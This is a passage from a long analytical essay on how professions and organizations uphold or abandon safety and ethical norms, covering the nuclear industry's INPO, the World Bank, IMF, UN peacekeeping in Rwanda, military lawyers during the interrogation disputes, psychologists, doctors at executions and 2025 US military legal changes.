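In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create a body to raise its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits the institute with much of the transformation in safety that followed. He drew heavily on interviews with people in the industry, and outsiders have few ways to check what they say because INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential.

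INPO sends teams to every American nuclear plant. The inspectors include experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, who watch the staff work and compare what they see with standards the industry helped write. They then give management a private report and a grade. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unique. The utilities oversee INPO but have also given it the authority to press any one of them to change.

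Much of that pressure falls on chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where INPO shows them their companies ranked from best to worst. Many had spent their careers in finance or coal and knew little about reactors, but they understood what it meant to be at the bottom of a list in front of their peers, and they could spend money on training and maintenance.

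These executives cared about one another's plants because an accident at any of them would hurt all the others. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, traces this to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every reactor owner contribute when damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, a small sum for a large utility. The companies probably had more to fear from the public and the regulator, who could turn against nuclear power altogether after a second accident.

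The regulator's power mattered most when peer pressure failed. For years, INPO had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO helped to bring down the chief executive, but only after the government had closed his plant.

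Other sources credit different groups. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements of the 1970s, whose members learnt enough engineering to find each plant's specific faults. It blames a Republican Congress for a later decline. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, says that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit, with INPO and several other bodies, including the industry's insurer, in supporting roles.

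The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, monitored several plants and found that workers, government inspectors and equipment failures had revealed problems, but the plants' internal auditors had not identified any. Those auditors worked for the plants, not for INPO, but INPO's approach depends on plants examining themselves honestly.

A more serious failure was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid had leaked onto the reactor's lid and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had seen acid deposits for years and attributed them to harmless leaks nearby. After more than 20 years of peer inspection, an INPO member had accepted a warning sign much as NASA had accepted erosion.

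### What pushed the power plants towards caution

All four groups learnt from respected seniors, shared a vocabulary that outsiders did not use and repeated procedures until they seemed natural. Yet most nuclear operators became more careful, while NASA's managers grew used to damage and many medical students learnt to resent the patients they would see most often.

The organizations differed partly in how they used good outcomes. NASA counted each safe return as evidence that the joint was safe. INPO circulates reports of mishaps so that staff at one plant can learn from near misses at others, which makes it harder to dismiss a fault because it did no harm. At Livermore, success could only reassure people, because a successful test confirmed the designers' skill and the absence of war seemed to confirm their theory of deterrence.

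It also mattered who checked the work. INPO's inspectors had no part in a plant's earlier decisions and had their own reasons to fear an accident there. At NASA, the people in a flight readiness review had often approved the previous flight, so a new objection implied that they had been wrong before. Kansas medical students copied the habits of the doctors who graded them. At Livermore, expert colleagues could criticize a weapon's design, but secrecy kept out most people who might have criticized its purpose.

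Finally, managers had stronger incentives to be cautious in nuclear power than at NASA. Delaying a shuttle launch embarrassed managers at once, while the benefit of waiting was invisible. A chief executive who neglected a reactor risked humiliation before his peers, higher insurance costs and an order to shut down. Because of these penalties, it is doubtful that INPO's members internalized safety in the strict sense. They may have calculated correctly that carelessness would ruin them. When the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

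Of the four cases compared here, people study Challenger because it exploded and INPO because nuclear plants became safer. Suppose 200 engineering programmes tolerate some departure from their designs and one ends in disaster. A researcher who reads only that programme's files will find the tolerated fault and may conclude that it was a warning. But the other 199 had similar faults on file, so the researcher learns little about how much such tolerance raises the risk. Shuttle reviewers likewise accepted anomalies in many parts that never destroyed a shuttle.

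In the nuclear case, INPO's effect is hard to separate from other changes, because regulation tightened and operators gained experience in the same years that INPO began its inspections. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to the institute, so there is no group of American plants outside it for comparison. The official record is also partly INPO's own work, because the regulator, the NRC, prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety with the institute.

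## Case histories of international organizations

Bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations hire mostly professionals and run on written rules, so they combine both kinds of carrier. Although governments created and fund these organizations, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* that the staff have power of their own. They also argued that the sources of this power help explain why the organizations often defeat their own purposes.

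### Authority and dysfunction

The staff of international organizations draw power from rules and expertise. Following Weber, Barnett and Finnemore argue that people in modern societies readily defer to officials who apply general rules. Expertise gives officials power because politicians who know less than they do end up letting them shape policy as well as carry it out. Rules and expertise also make the staff look neutral, and people are less likely to fight a decision they think is merely technical.

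Officials in international organizations use their authority to classify people and problems. Staff at the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, help decide who counts as a refugee and who is only a migrant. They also came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, and so saw no need to consult refugees before sending them home. Officials also define terms. Once "development" covered rural life and basic needs, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had grounds to post advisers inside governments. Officials spread norms too, often further than they planned. A course for police officers can grow into a plan to remake a country's institutions, because trained police need courts, courts need lawyers and lawyers need a legal code.

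Barnett and Finnemore call behaviour dysfunctional when it undermines an organization's stated goals, and pathological when the organization's own bureaucratic culture causes the dysfunction. They describe five ways bureaucratic culture can do this.

| Mechanism | What the staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrationality of rationalization | Treat a procedure as if it were the goal | UN and other officials held elections in Bosnia that ratified the ethnic cleansing outsiders had intervened to prevent |
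| Bureaucratic universalism | Apply a general rule where local facts don't fit it | In the Asian financial crisis, the IMF prescribed budget cuts to governments that had not overspent |
| Normalization of deviance | Make exceptions until the exception becomes the rule | UNHCR gradually relaxed its conditions for sending refugees home, and more of them went back against their will |
| Insulation | Overlook facts that don't fit their shared training | World Bank staff described Lesotho in terms that historians and geographers would hardly recognize |
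| Cultural contestation | Pull in different directions because divisions hold different norms | UNHCR's protection officers insisted on refugees' rights, while its regional bureaus would risk an early return to help a peace deal |

The first three mechanisms should occur to some degree in any bureaucracy. Vague missions, poor feedback and strong professional cultures make them worse and help produce the other two. Barnett and Finnemore chose their examples to illustrate these claimed tendencies rather than to test them, and with five mechanisms, almost any failure will fit at least one. Barnett and Finnemore took normalization of deviance from Vaughan's study of the space shuttle and knew of no research on it in international organizations, so they suggested the refugee example themselves.

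Barnett and Finnemore developed the argument in a 2004 book, *Rules for the World*. Seabrooke and Sending, who trace much of what staff value to their professions, object that it treats each organization as too separate from the world outside it. Their objection applies better to the World Bank and the IMF, where the staff's norms came largely from economics, than to UN peacekeeping, where the UN largely developed the norms itself.

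### Poverty at the World Bank

The test of "good economics", which led World Bank economists to resist anti-poverty projects, can work against the poor even if the economists wish them no harm and never have to ask whether poor people matter. In an invented example, a road costs $10 million and will save $15 million in transport costs. A set of village clinics also costs $10 million, but economists can put a price on only $6 million of the benefits, mostly the wages that healthier people will earn. Nobody has agreed on a price for less pain or fewer child deaths, so the appraisal counts them as zero. The clinics therefore fail the test that the road passes, however large their unpriced benefits are.

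The choice of data can have the same effect. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer who found that World Bank staff gathered the usual data and derived goals from it, rather than choosing goals first and then gathering the data they needed. The anthropologist James Ferguson found something similar when he compared the Bank's report on Lesotho with conditions in the country. The report presented only the problems that the Bank knew how to solve, and Ferguson linked this to a series of failed projects.

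Outsiders found the World Bank's judgements hard to challenge because it had more expertise in development than almost anyone else. Its staff also presented their work as free of politics. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) quotes Alden Clausen, a former president of the Bank, as saying that "our ideology is economics".

The economists did not prevail completely, however. Barnett and Finnemore list "basic human needs" among the ideas that became part of the accepted meaning of development. The Bank may have adopted the norm officially while many of its staff kept appraising projects as before. Kate Weaver's finding of contradictions between the Bank's mandate and its practice, summarized by Seabrooke and Sending, is consistent with this interpretation.

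Professional training is one possible explanation for the norms the World Bank promotes, but Finnemore and Sikkink write that the Bank's structure and its relations with member states and private finance also filter those norms. The Bank raises much of its money by selling bonds, which gives its managers their own reason to prefer projects with measurable returns.

### Free movement of capital at the IMF

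The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and attaches conditions to its loans. From the mid-1980s its staff also encouraged governments to lift capital controls, which are limits on moving money across borders, such as a tax on foreigners who buy local bonds. *Normative change from within* (Chwieroth 2008) argues that the staff began this without active encouragement from the Fund's management or member states, and attributes the change to recruitment, adaptation and learning inside the Fund. Critics, by contrast, usually blamed the US Treasury and Wall Street.

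Chwieroth's 2010 book *Capital ideas* gives a longer account, using a survey, archives and interviews to follow the Fund's debate from the 1940s to early 2009. The Fund's behaviour changed during those years although its major rules did not, so a change in the written rules can't explain the shift.

To test whether beliefs mattered, Chwieroth needed to know what economists had believed decades earlier. *Testing and measuring the role of ideas* (Chwieroth 2007) proposed using a person's organizational background as an indicator of those beliefs. If an institution was known for favouring free markets, someone who came from it probably favoured them too. He could then test statistically how far the presence of such people explained the Fund's support for lifting capital controls. In *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, he coded the professional training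 of national policymakers to study why their governments opened their capital accounts.

Educational background is a rough guide to belief, since some graduates reject what they were taught. It also cannot show whether graduates hold a belief because their university taught it or because of a selection effect.

Lang and colleagues ran a more demanding test of how much individuals matter at the Fund. They followed 835 mission chiefs, the officials who lead negotiations with countries, and coded more than 15,000 loan conditions set between 1980 and 2016. Many chiefs served in several countries, so the researchers could check whether one who set unusually many conditions in Jamaica and Chile also did so in Argentina, after allowing for each country's usual treatment, the year and the state of the economy. They found no sign that the Fund assigned chiefs to countries based on the chiefs' views.

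Chiefs whose record elsewhere was one standard deviation above the average set about 6 per cent more conditions, or roughly two extra. Chiefs who leaned towards tax rises by one standard deviation more set 12.7 per cent more conditions requiring them. Bolivia shows what this could mean for a borrower. A Yale-educated economist negotiated its 1998 programme, which contained no conditions that extended the reach of markets. A Chicago-trained successor took over in 1999 and immediately demanded several such conditions, mostly the privatization of state companies. The successor later added similar conditions in Peru.

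The policies in IMF programmes varied with where the economists running them had studied, though not quite as expected. Graduates of "saltwater" departments near the American coasts, such as Harvard's, where economists saw more use for government, set fewer spending limits and fewer market-oriented conditions than average. Graduates of "freshwater" departments such as Chicago's, which distrusted government intervention, ran programmes close to the average. Lang and colleagues do not claim that education caused the difference, because students choose their universities.

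Another test found no statistically significant evidence that the Fund had moulded its mission chiefs over their careers. This is surprising for an organization known for its discipline, but the test followed people who were already senior enough to lead a mission, so it could have missed changes in their first years at the Fund.

The IMF later softened its view of capital controls. Its 2012 policy accepted temporary controls on capital inflows as a last resort but kept liberalization as the broader aim, according to *Deciphering the Review of the IMF’s Institutional View on Capital Flows*, by the Indian research group Madhyam. In 2016 a widely read IMF paper went further and appeared to cast doubt on key parts of free-market economics, as Foroohar (2016) reported in *IMF Seems to Disavow Parts of Neoliberalism*.

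The chapter *The IMF and capital account liberalization* treats free capital movement as a norm that failed to become established. Nearly every other item on the list of market reforms known as the Washington Consensus became a global norm. John Williamson, who drew up the original list, had left free capital movement off it because he thought no consensus was possible. Chwieroth describes a long dispute within the Fund between "gradualists" and supporters of a "big bang". Many of the staff had accepted the norm without internalizing it, which may be why the Fund could retreat from it without replacing its economists.

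### Ecologists around the Mediterranean

In the 1970s the countries around the Mediterranean agreed to clean up the sea. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, the political scientist Peter Haas found that ecologists got their norms adopted over those of others partly by persuading governments to create new clean-up agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

At the World Bank, advocates of putting basic needs first had to get past the economists who already held the posts. The ecologists avoided this problem because a new agency has no existing staff to persuade. Its employees already agreed when they arrived. This large-scale selection effect worked faster than persuading every ministry official who handled sewage or ports.

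But a government that sets up an agency to clean the sea probably already wants a cleaner sea. The ecologists' appointments may therefore have been partly a result of the change they seem to have caused. Comparing governments that were equally worried about pollution but hired different specialists would help to show how much influence the specialists had.

### Neutrality in Rwanda

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and plans to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Dallaire intended to seize the weapons. Headquarters replied that this went beyond his mandate and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose party's militia was arming. The massacres began in April and killed some 800,000 people in about three months. Two weeks after they began,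 the Security Council cut the force from about 2,500 to 270.

Michael Barnett worked at the US mission to the UN during the Rwandan genocide. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he argues that peacekeeping norms made inaction look proper to the officials involved. Peacekeepers were supposed to operate with the consent of both sides and favour neither, and a raid on one side's weapons would have broken both rules. As long as officials saw the killing as a return to civil war, the rules required them to seek a ceasefire or leave. Calling it genocide would have made neutrality much harder to defend.

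Following this norm of restraint helped leave people unprotected. Dallaire had to justify wanting to act, while the officials who told him to wait could point to his mandate. The Challenger engineers faced a similar burden of proof, but they had to justify wanting to wait.

Barnett and Finnemore describe related behaviour in Bosnia. The UN envoy Yasushi Akashi had avoided force in Cambodia, with some success, and critics say he followed the same rule in Bosnia when force could have protected the "safe havens" the UN had promised to defend. Other UN staff thought helping victims should come first, and as a result the UN adopted a string of contradictory policies.

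Fear could have produced the same caution. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, and UN officials worried, as Barnett notes, that another disaster would end peacekeeping. An official who holds back to protect his organization is calculating, even if he describes his decision in the language of neutrality.

### How much powerful states explain

Scholars who emphasize state power would say this attention to staff is misplaced, because officials do what the most powerful members want or allow. The political scientist Robert Keohane told Barnett and Finnemore that international organizations often adopt policies because they are weak, not because they are autonomous. Governments rule out the best options, and the staff choose among the rest. Barnett and Finnemore reply that many such theories assume staff have no independence, so their proponents never test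 for it.

The argument from state power is strongest for Rwanda. The UN has no army, so even if the Secretariat had demanded intervention, governments would have had to send the soldiers. The United States opposed a larger force, and Belgium withdrew its troops after ten of them were killed and urged other countries to do the same. Governments unwilling to risk their soldiers would have kept them home even without a norm of neutrality. Barnett's account explains more about January, when UN officials rejected Dallaire's plan without taking his warning to the full Council. Even then, the officials probably had some idea of what the Council would accept.

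Lang and colleagues found that an IMF mission chief's leanings had no statistically significant effect on loan conditions for close allies of the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, but did affect conditions for other countries. This fits the theory that governments leave officials alone in ordinary times and take control when they have a lot at stake. But splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each group, so the result doesn't prove that staff had no influence over loans to allies.

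If Chwieroth is right that IMF staff started the campaign against capital controls unprompted, state power explains its origin less well. But states had given the staff enough discretion to start it, and American officials had little reason to stop a policy that suited American banks. A better test of the staff's own influence would be a case in which they kept promoting a norm against the wishes of the Fund's main shareholders.

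The evidence on the World Bank is mixed. Governments and bond buyers could both favour projects with measurable returns, so the economists' norm may have matched their funders' interests. In the Mediterranean, governments clearly mattered because they created the agencies and made the appointments. But that isn't evidence that the most powerful governments dictated the outcome, and the ecologists may still have changed what their governments wanted.

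### Hiring people or retraining them

These cases suggest that an organization may change its norms sooner by hiring different people than by retraining its existing staff. The IMF's mission chiefs kept their leanings through years in a strict organization, and European Commission officials seem to have kept views they formed before they came to Brussels. The Mediterranean ecologists gained influence through appointments. At the World Bank, according to research cited by Lang and colleagues, projects were more likely to take account of gender when more women helped design them.

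How quickly hiring spreads a norm through an organization depends on turnover. Suppose that 5 per cent of the staff leave each year, that none of the original staff hold the norm and that every replacement does. After ten years, about 40 per cent of the staff will hold it. A training programme would have to convert four in ten of the original staff in that time to match this. A new agency can start with a staff who all hold the norm, which may be why the ecologists wanted one.

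Experience at work can still change people. *Climate Cascades*, a study of the IMF, found that staff were more likely to start raising climate risks when they worked on countries where those risks were conspicuous, and that they kept raising them after they were reassigned to other countries. Chwieroth credits adaptation and learning as well as recruitment. Working on a country with flooded farmland may change an economist more than a course on climate policy would, so an organization could change some of its norms by reassigning its existing staff.

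Hiring can change an organization's norms only if suitable candidates exist. Organizations that recruit from the same few university departments will keep getting the same norms through normative isomorphism, however often they replace their staff. An employer that wants different norms has to recruit from other schools or professions, or wait for universities to change what they teach.

An organization that hires only people who share a better norm is still insulated. An agency full of ecologists may overlook a fishing town's lost wages, just as the World Bank's economists overlooked benefits they could not price.

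## Case histories of military lawyers and doctors under government pressure

Governments mostly let World Bank and IMF staff apply the norms of their profession. Lawyers and doctors who work for a government face more pressure when it wants them to do something their profession forbids. The government can promote or dismiss them, look for a more willing colleague, and often change the law they cite against it.

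### Submarines, bombers and gas

Legro (1997) asked in *Which norms matter* whether strong international norms had restrained the armed services in the Second World War. He compared three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. He rated each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. He rated the submarine rules strongest. A 1936 protocol required submarines to see a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. He rated the bombing rules weakest, because governments had never adopted the draft their lawyers drew up in 1923.

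The strength of the norms did not predict whether Britain and Germany would follow them. A German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia on the first day of Britain's war, against orders, and within months the German navy had abandoned most of the protocol's limits on submarine warfare. The two countries avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for longer, and neither ever used gas against the other's troops.

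Legro found that each service's culture, meaning the beliefs about how to fight built into its plans, training and equipment, was a better predictor. German submariners had prepared for a war on trade. The Royal Navy cared most about battleships and kept to the submarine rules for months after Germany broke them. British bomber commanders had long planned to attack the enemy's industry and morale, and pressed to lift the limits on bombing. Most army officers disliked gas, which slowed an advance and burdened their own troops.

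Fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint over gas, but it did not prevent the bombing of cities or the sinking of ships, for which each side could also retaliate. The US Navy is harder to fit into Legro's account. It had trained its submariners mainly to attack warships, yet within hours of Pearl Harbor it ordered them to sink Japanese shipping without restriction. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol but did not add to his sentence for it, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

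Legro's result suggests that a treaty restrains an army only if someone builds it into how the army fights. American forces give much of that work to lawyers.

### The lawyer beside the commander

A lawyer in the US armed forces is called a judge advocate. Suppose planners want to bomb a radio mast beside a block of flats. The judge advocate asks whether the enemy uses the mast, checks it against the list of protected sites, and looks at the estimate of civilian deaths. She may ask whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare some residents. Then she tells the commander whether the strike would be lawful, and the commander decides whether to order it. Judge advocates also advise on whether the military may hold a prisoner and how guards and interrogators may treat him.

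According to Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, military lawyers start from military necessity and assume that the law must accommodate it, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and human rights. The two groups therefore disagree about what particular rules mean. A judge advocate who approves a strike that a human rights group condemns may be following her profession's norms. The same outlook probably helps her when she objects, because the commander knows that she has no general wish to stop him fighting.

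Dickinson (2010), in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, interviewed judge advocates to find out when commanders heed legal advice. She concluded that it depends on how the military organizes its lawyers. They have the most influence when they work alongside the troops, know the rules and believe in them, answer to their own legal hierarchy, and can bring about rewards or penalties.

Her evidence comes from lawyers describing their own influence, and they may recall commanders who listened to them more readily than commanders who stopped inviting them to meetings. But her point about working alongside the troops fits Bell's surveys, in which soldiers gave poor ratings to legal officers from higher headquarters.

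Her conditions also conflict with each other. Lawyers who live with a unit learn how it works and earn its trust, but they also come to depend on the commander, who writes their performance reports. Military law gives them some protection by entitling them to write directly to the lawyer at the headquarters above. Each also holds a licence from a state, which can revoke it regardless of the commander's opinion.

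### The dispute over harsh interrogation

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Third Geneva Convention did not apply to the conflict with al Qaeda. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008), his order ruled out applying a provision that guarantees every prisoner a minimum of humane treatment. Bush still told the armed forces to treat prisoners humanely, but as a matter of policy, and he promised to follow the conventions' principles only as far as military necessity allowed.

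The Pentagon's legal office had begun asking about harsher methods two months earlier. It turned to the agency that oversees the training of American troops to withstand capture. Instructors strip students, hood them, disrupt their sleep and put them in stress positions, partly in imitation of Chinese interrogators who extracted false confessions during the Korean War. The training is meant to prepare soldiers for an enemy who ignores the Geneva Conventions.

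The committee knew of no similar request before December 2001. Perhaps nobody at the Pentagon had ever thought of taking methods for American interrogators from the course, as we would expect if the norm had been internalized. But officials had also seldom been so desperate for information from prisoners.

In October 2002 the commander at Guantánamo Bay asked for permission to use techniques influenced by this training. His lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, was the first uniformed lawyer to rule on the request, and she wrote a legal review supporting it. She later said she had expected more senior lawyers to check her work.

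Lawyers for all four services raised concerns in November, and those for the Marine Corps warned that some of the techniques could expose American personnel to prosecution. Jane Dalton, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began a fuller review. According to the committee, William Haynes, the Defense Department's civilian general counsel, stopped it. He then recommended most of the techniques to the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who approved them on 2 December.

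The objection that succeeded went through Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. Military investigators and FBI agents at Guantánamo had opposed the plan for questioning Mohammed al Khatani, a suspected member of the 9/11 plot. The military investigators then received orders to "stand clear". In December the head of the Navy's investigative service took the matter to Mora. Mora was a civilian who answered to the secretary of the Navy, so Haynes could not order him to drop it.

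Mora protested to Haynes twice without result. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes an unsigned memo describing the techniques as at least cruel treatment and possibly torture, and said he would sign it that afternoon. Rumsfeld rescinded his approval the same day, six weeks after giving it. A signed memo would have become an official record, and anyone who kept the techniques in use would have had to explain why he ignored it. The committee's hearing record, *The Origins of Aggressive Interrogation Techniques* (2008), shows that Haynes, Mora, Dalton and Beaver all appeared in June 2008.

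Rumsfeld asked a working group to propose a new policy. The top uniformed lawyers of the services sent it written objections, arguing among other things that harsh methods could violate military criminal law and endanger captured Americans. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, had read the law much more permissively, and the group's leaders presented that reading as controlling. Mora did not learn until the following year that they had completed their report. In April 2003 Rumsfeld approved 24 techniques, a milder list than December's, but allowed requests for techniques beyond it. Interrogators began a special plan for one prisoner, Mohamedou Slahi, before anyone had approved it.

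Rescinding the December list did not stop its techniques from spreading either. Special forces in Iraq adopted an interrogation policy from Afghanistan, where the techniques were already in use. In September 2003, the headquarters in Iraq issued a harsh policy of its own. Lawyers at the command above it objected, and the headquarters issued a revised policy within weeks, but guards and interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison still abused detainees that autumn. In *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, the committee's chairman accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame to low-ranking soldiers (Levin, 2009).

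The lawyers had more success outside the Pentagon, though it came late. In the spring of 2003 a group of senior military lawyers took their concerns to the New York City Bar Association. The Justice Department withdrew its opinion after a new head of the Office of Legal Counsel read it. In 2004 Congress barred anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top uniformed lawyers. Senator Lindsey Graham, an Air Force Reserve lawyer, put the top lawyers' 2003 memos on the public record. In 2005 Congress limited military interrogators to the techniques in the army's manual. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva provision Bush had set aside applied to the conflict with al Qaeda.

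So most senior military lawyers kept to the norm, while the organization violated it for about three years. The lawyers' objections gave Congress a professional record to act on, but the photographs from Abu Ghraib probably did more to prompt action.

### The psychologists' association

Psychologists also advised interrogators at Guantánamo on how to put pressure on prisoners. Their professional body, the American Psychological Association, might have forbidden this. In 2005 it set up a task force on the ethics of national security work, and six of the nine voting members had military or intelligence ties. The task force concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations as long as they took no part in torture. The association's board adopted the report within days, without waiting for its larger council.

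In November 2014 the American Psychological Association (APA) hired David Hoffman, a Chicago lawyer, to investigate. Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, found that the association's ethics director and others had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose enough that they restricted psychologists no more than the department's own rules did. According to Hoffman, the APA officials' main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists and had done much to help the profession grow.

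Several military psychologists he named rejected this account and sued for defamation, arguing that the department's rules already banned abuse by 2005 and that working with its officials on guidelines was ordinary consultation. The second argument is partly persuasive, since professional bodies routinely consult employers, but consultation does not explain why so many of the task force's voting members came from the side whose conduct was in question.

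The contrast with psychiatrists supports Abbott's theory that professions compete for work. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to participate directly in interrogations, and the American Medical Association took a similar position. In response, the Pentagon said it would rely on psychologists. The psychiatrists' refusal left more of this work to psychologists, who had reason to accept it because they had long competed with psychiatrists for status and patients.

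Members of the psychologists' association voted in 2008 to bar work at sites that violated international law, but the leadership did little to enforce the vote. After Hoffman's report, the association's council voted 157 to one to ban members from national security interrogations, and the Pentagon then withdrew psychologists from that work at Guantánamo. The Pentagon had evidently wanted the association's approval. In 2005 the association's officials could have used this to ask for stricter rules, but they used it to win favour instead.

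### Doctors in the execution chamber

Most American states that carry out executions use lethal injection, which requires someone to find a vein, measure the drugs and notice if the prisoner is still awake. Doctors are trained to do these things, but the American Medical Association has told them since 1980 not to take part. Its ban covers prescribing or injecting the drugs, choosing the injection site, monitoring vital signs and giving technical advice. A doctor may certify the death once someone else has declared the prisoner dead.

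Many doctors say they would do what the ban forbids. Farber and colleagues (2001), in *Physicians' Willingness To Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment*, received answers from 413 doctors, fewer than half of those they approached. Of those who answered, 41 per cent said they would carry out at least one of the forbidden acts, and 19 per cent said they would inject the drugs themselves. Only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines. Like the programmers who had never heard of their code of ethics, most were unaware of the rule and so had not rejected it.

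Doctors have responded differently to real requests. In 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to have an anaesthetist oversee its executions. The state wrote to 298 anaesthetists and none agreed. If 19 per cent had been willing, about 57 should have agreed. Even if one in a hundred had been willing, the chance that all 298 would decline was about one in 20. California has executed nobody since 2006, when two anaesthetists withdrew shortly before an execution after learning that they might have to step in if the prisoner woke.

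Anaesthetists may differ from other doctors, because lethal injection looks uncomfortably like their daily work and their society's president had just advised them to stay away. They may also have feared lawsuits and publicity, which a doctor does not risk by ticking "yes" on a survey. The doctors turned out to be more restrained than the survey suggested, whereas surveys in the case of Bell's cadets may have made soldiers look more restrained than they were.

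States have found doctors to help with executions despite the AMA's opposition. For *When Law and Ethics Collide*, Gawande (2006) interviewed four doctors and a nurse who between them had helped with at least 45 executions. Some had agreed only to watch a heart monitor or pronounce death, but helped when a technician could not find a vein and everyone in the room looked at them. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. Others helped because they thought it wrong to leave a dying man to unskilled people. The AMA answers that a doctor who makes killing gentler is still using medicine to kill, and that the prisoner has not asked for the doctor's care.

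Missouri had relied on a surgeon who supervised 54 executions. He admitted in court that he was dyslexic and sometimes changed the dose on his own judgement. The judge barred him from further executions in the state, but he later took part in one in Arizona. Meanwhile, an appeals court dropped the requirement for an anaesthetist.

A ban on doctors taking part in executions fails if the state can find one who is willing. If one doctor in 10,000 is willing, a state with 20,000 doctors can expect to find two. States can also carry out executions without doctors. Prison staff or paramedics often insert the intravenous lines, and in 2024 Alabama began executing people with nitrogen gas, which requires no lines. The first man executed this way had survived an earlier attempt at lethal injection in which staff failed to place the lines in time.

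### American military lawyers since 2025

In February 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominees to fill those posts and the equivalent one in the Navy. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks" to a president's orders. He also complained that these officers had traditionally chosen one another, which he said let a small, insulated group preserve the status quo. Hegseth had argued for years that lawyers and restrictive rules of engagement endangered American soldiers.

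His complaint about insulation has some basis in theory, since professions do reproduce their own norms through hiring and promotion. An elected government also has a fair claim to choose its senior advisers. Critics, including many retired military lawyers, replied that a judge advocate's job includes telling commanders what they may not do. Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon official, said that officials who plan to break the law get rid of lawyers who might slow them down. The 2004 statute protects the top lawyers' advice from interference but does not protect the lawyers from being fired.

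The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Hegseth had also brought in his former personal lawyer, Tim Parlatore, to help overhaul the military's legal corps. The same month, news organizations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices it had set up under the previous administration to reduce civilian deaths, which were created after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Congress had required one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, by law, but an office required by law can still lose its staff. In September Hegseth approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, and told a gathering of generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement".

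On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, killing 11 people. By the end of the year they had killed more than 100 in such strikes, which continued into 2026. The legal dispute is over how officials classify the drug trade. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organizations. On that view, the crews are enemy fighters and the military may attack them on sight. The Pentagon added that the drugs kill Americans in large numbers and that lawyers had approved the operations at every level.

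Critics argue that there is no armed conflict because selling drugs, however deadly, is not an armed attack. If they are right, the crews are criminal suspects, and officers may kill them only to stop an immediate threat to life. For decades, the Coast Guard had intercepted such boats and arrested their crews. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the strikes extrajudicial killings.

The first strike raised a narrower problem, because a second attack killed two survivors as they clung to the wreckage. The law protects the shipwrecked even in war, and the Pentagon's own manual cites an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House said the admiral in command had acted lawfully to destroy the boat. Defenders of the second attack argued that the wreck still held cocaine and that the men might have called for help and resumed their voyage. But nearly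 anyone shipwrecked might be rescued, so under that argument the rule would protect very few people.

NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at the command responsible for the region had concluded before the strikes began that they could be unlawful, but that more senior officials, including lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer who knew about the operations had raised such concerns with lawyers in the chain of command. If the report is right, a military lawyer objected through the proper channel and the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that took precedence over his, as happened in 2003.

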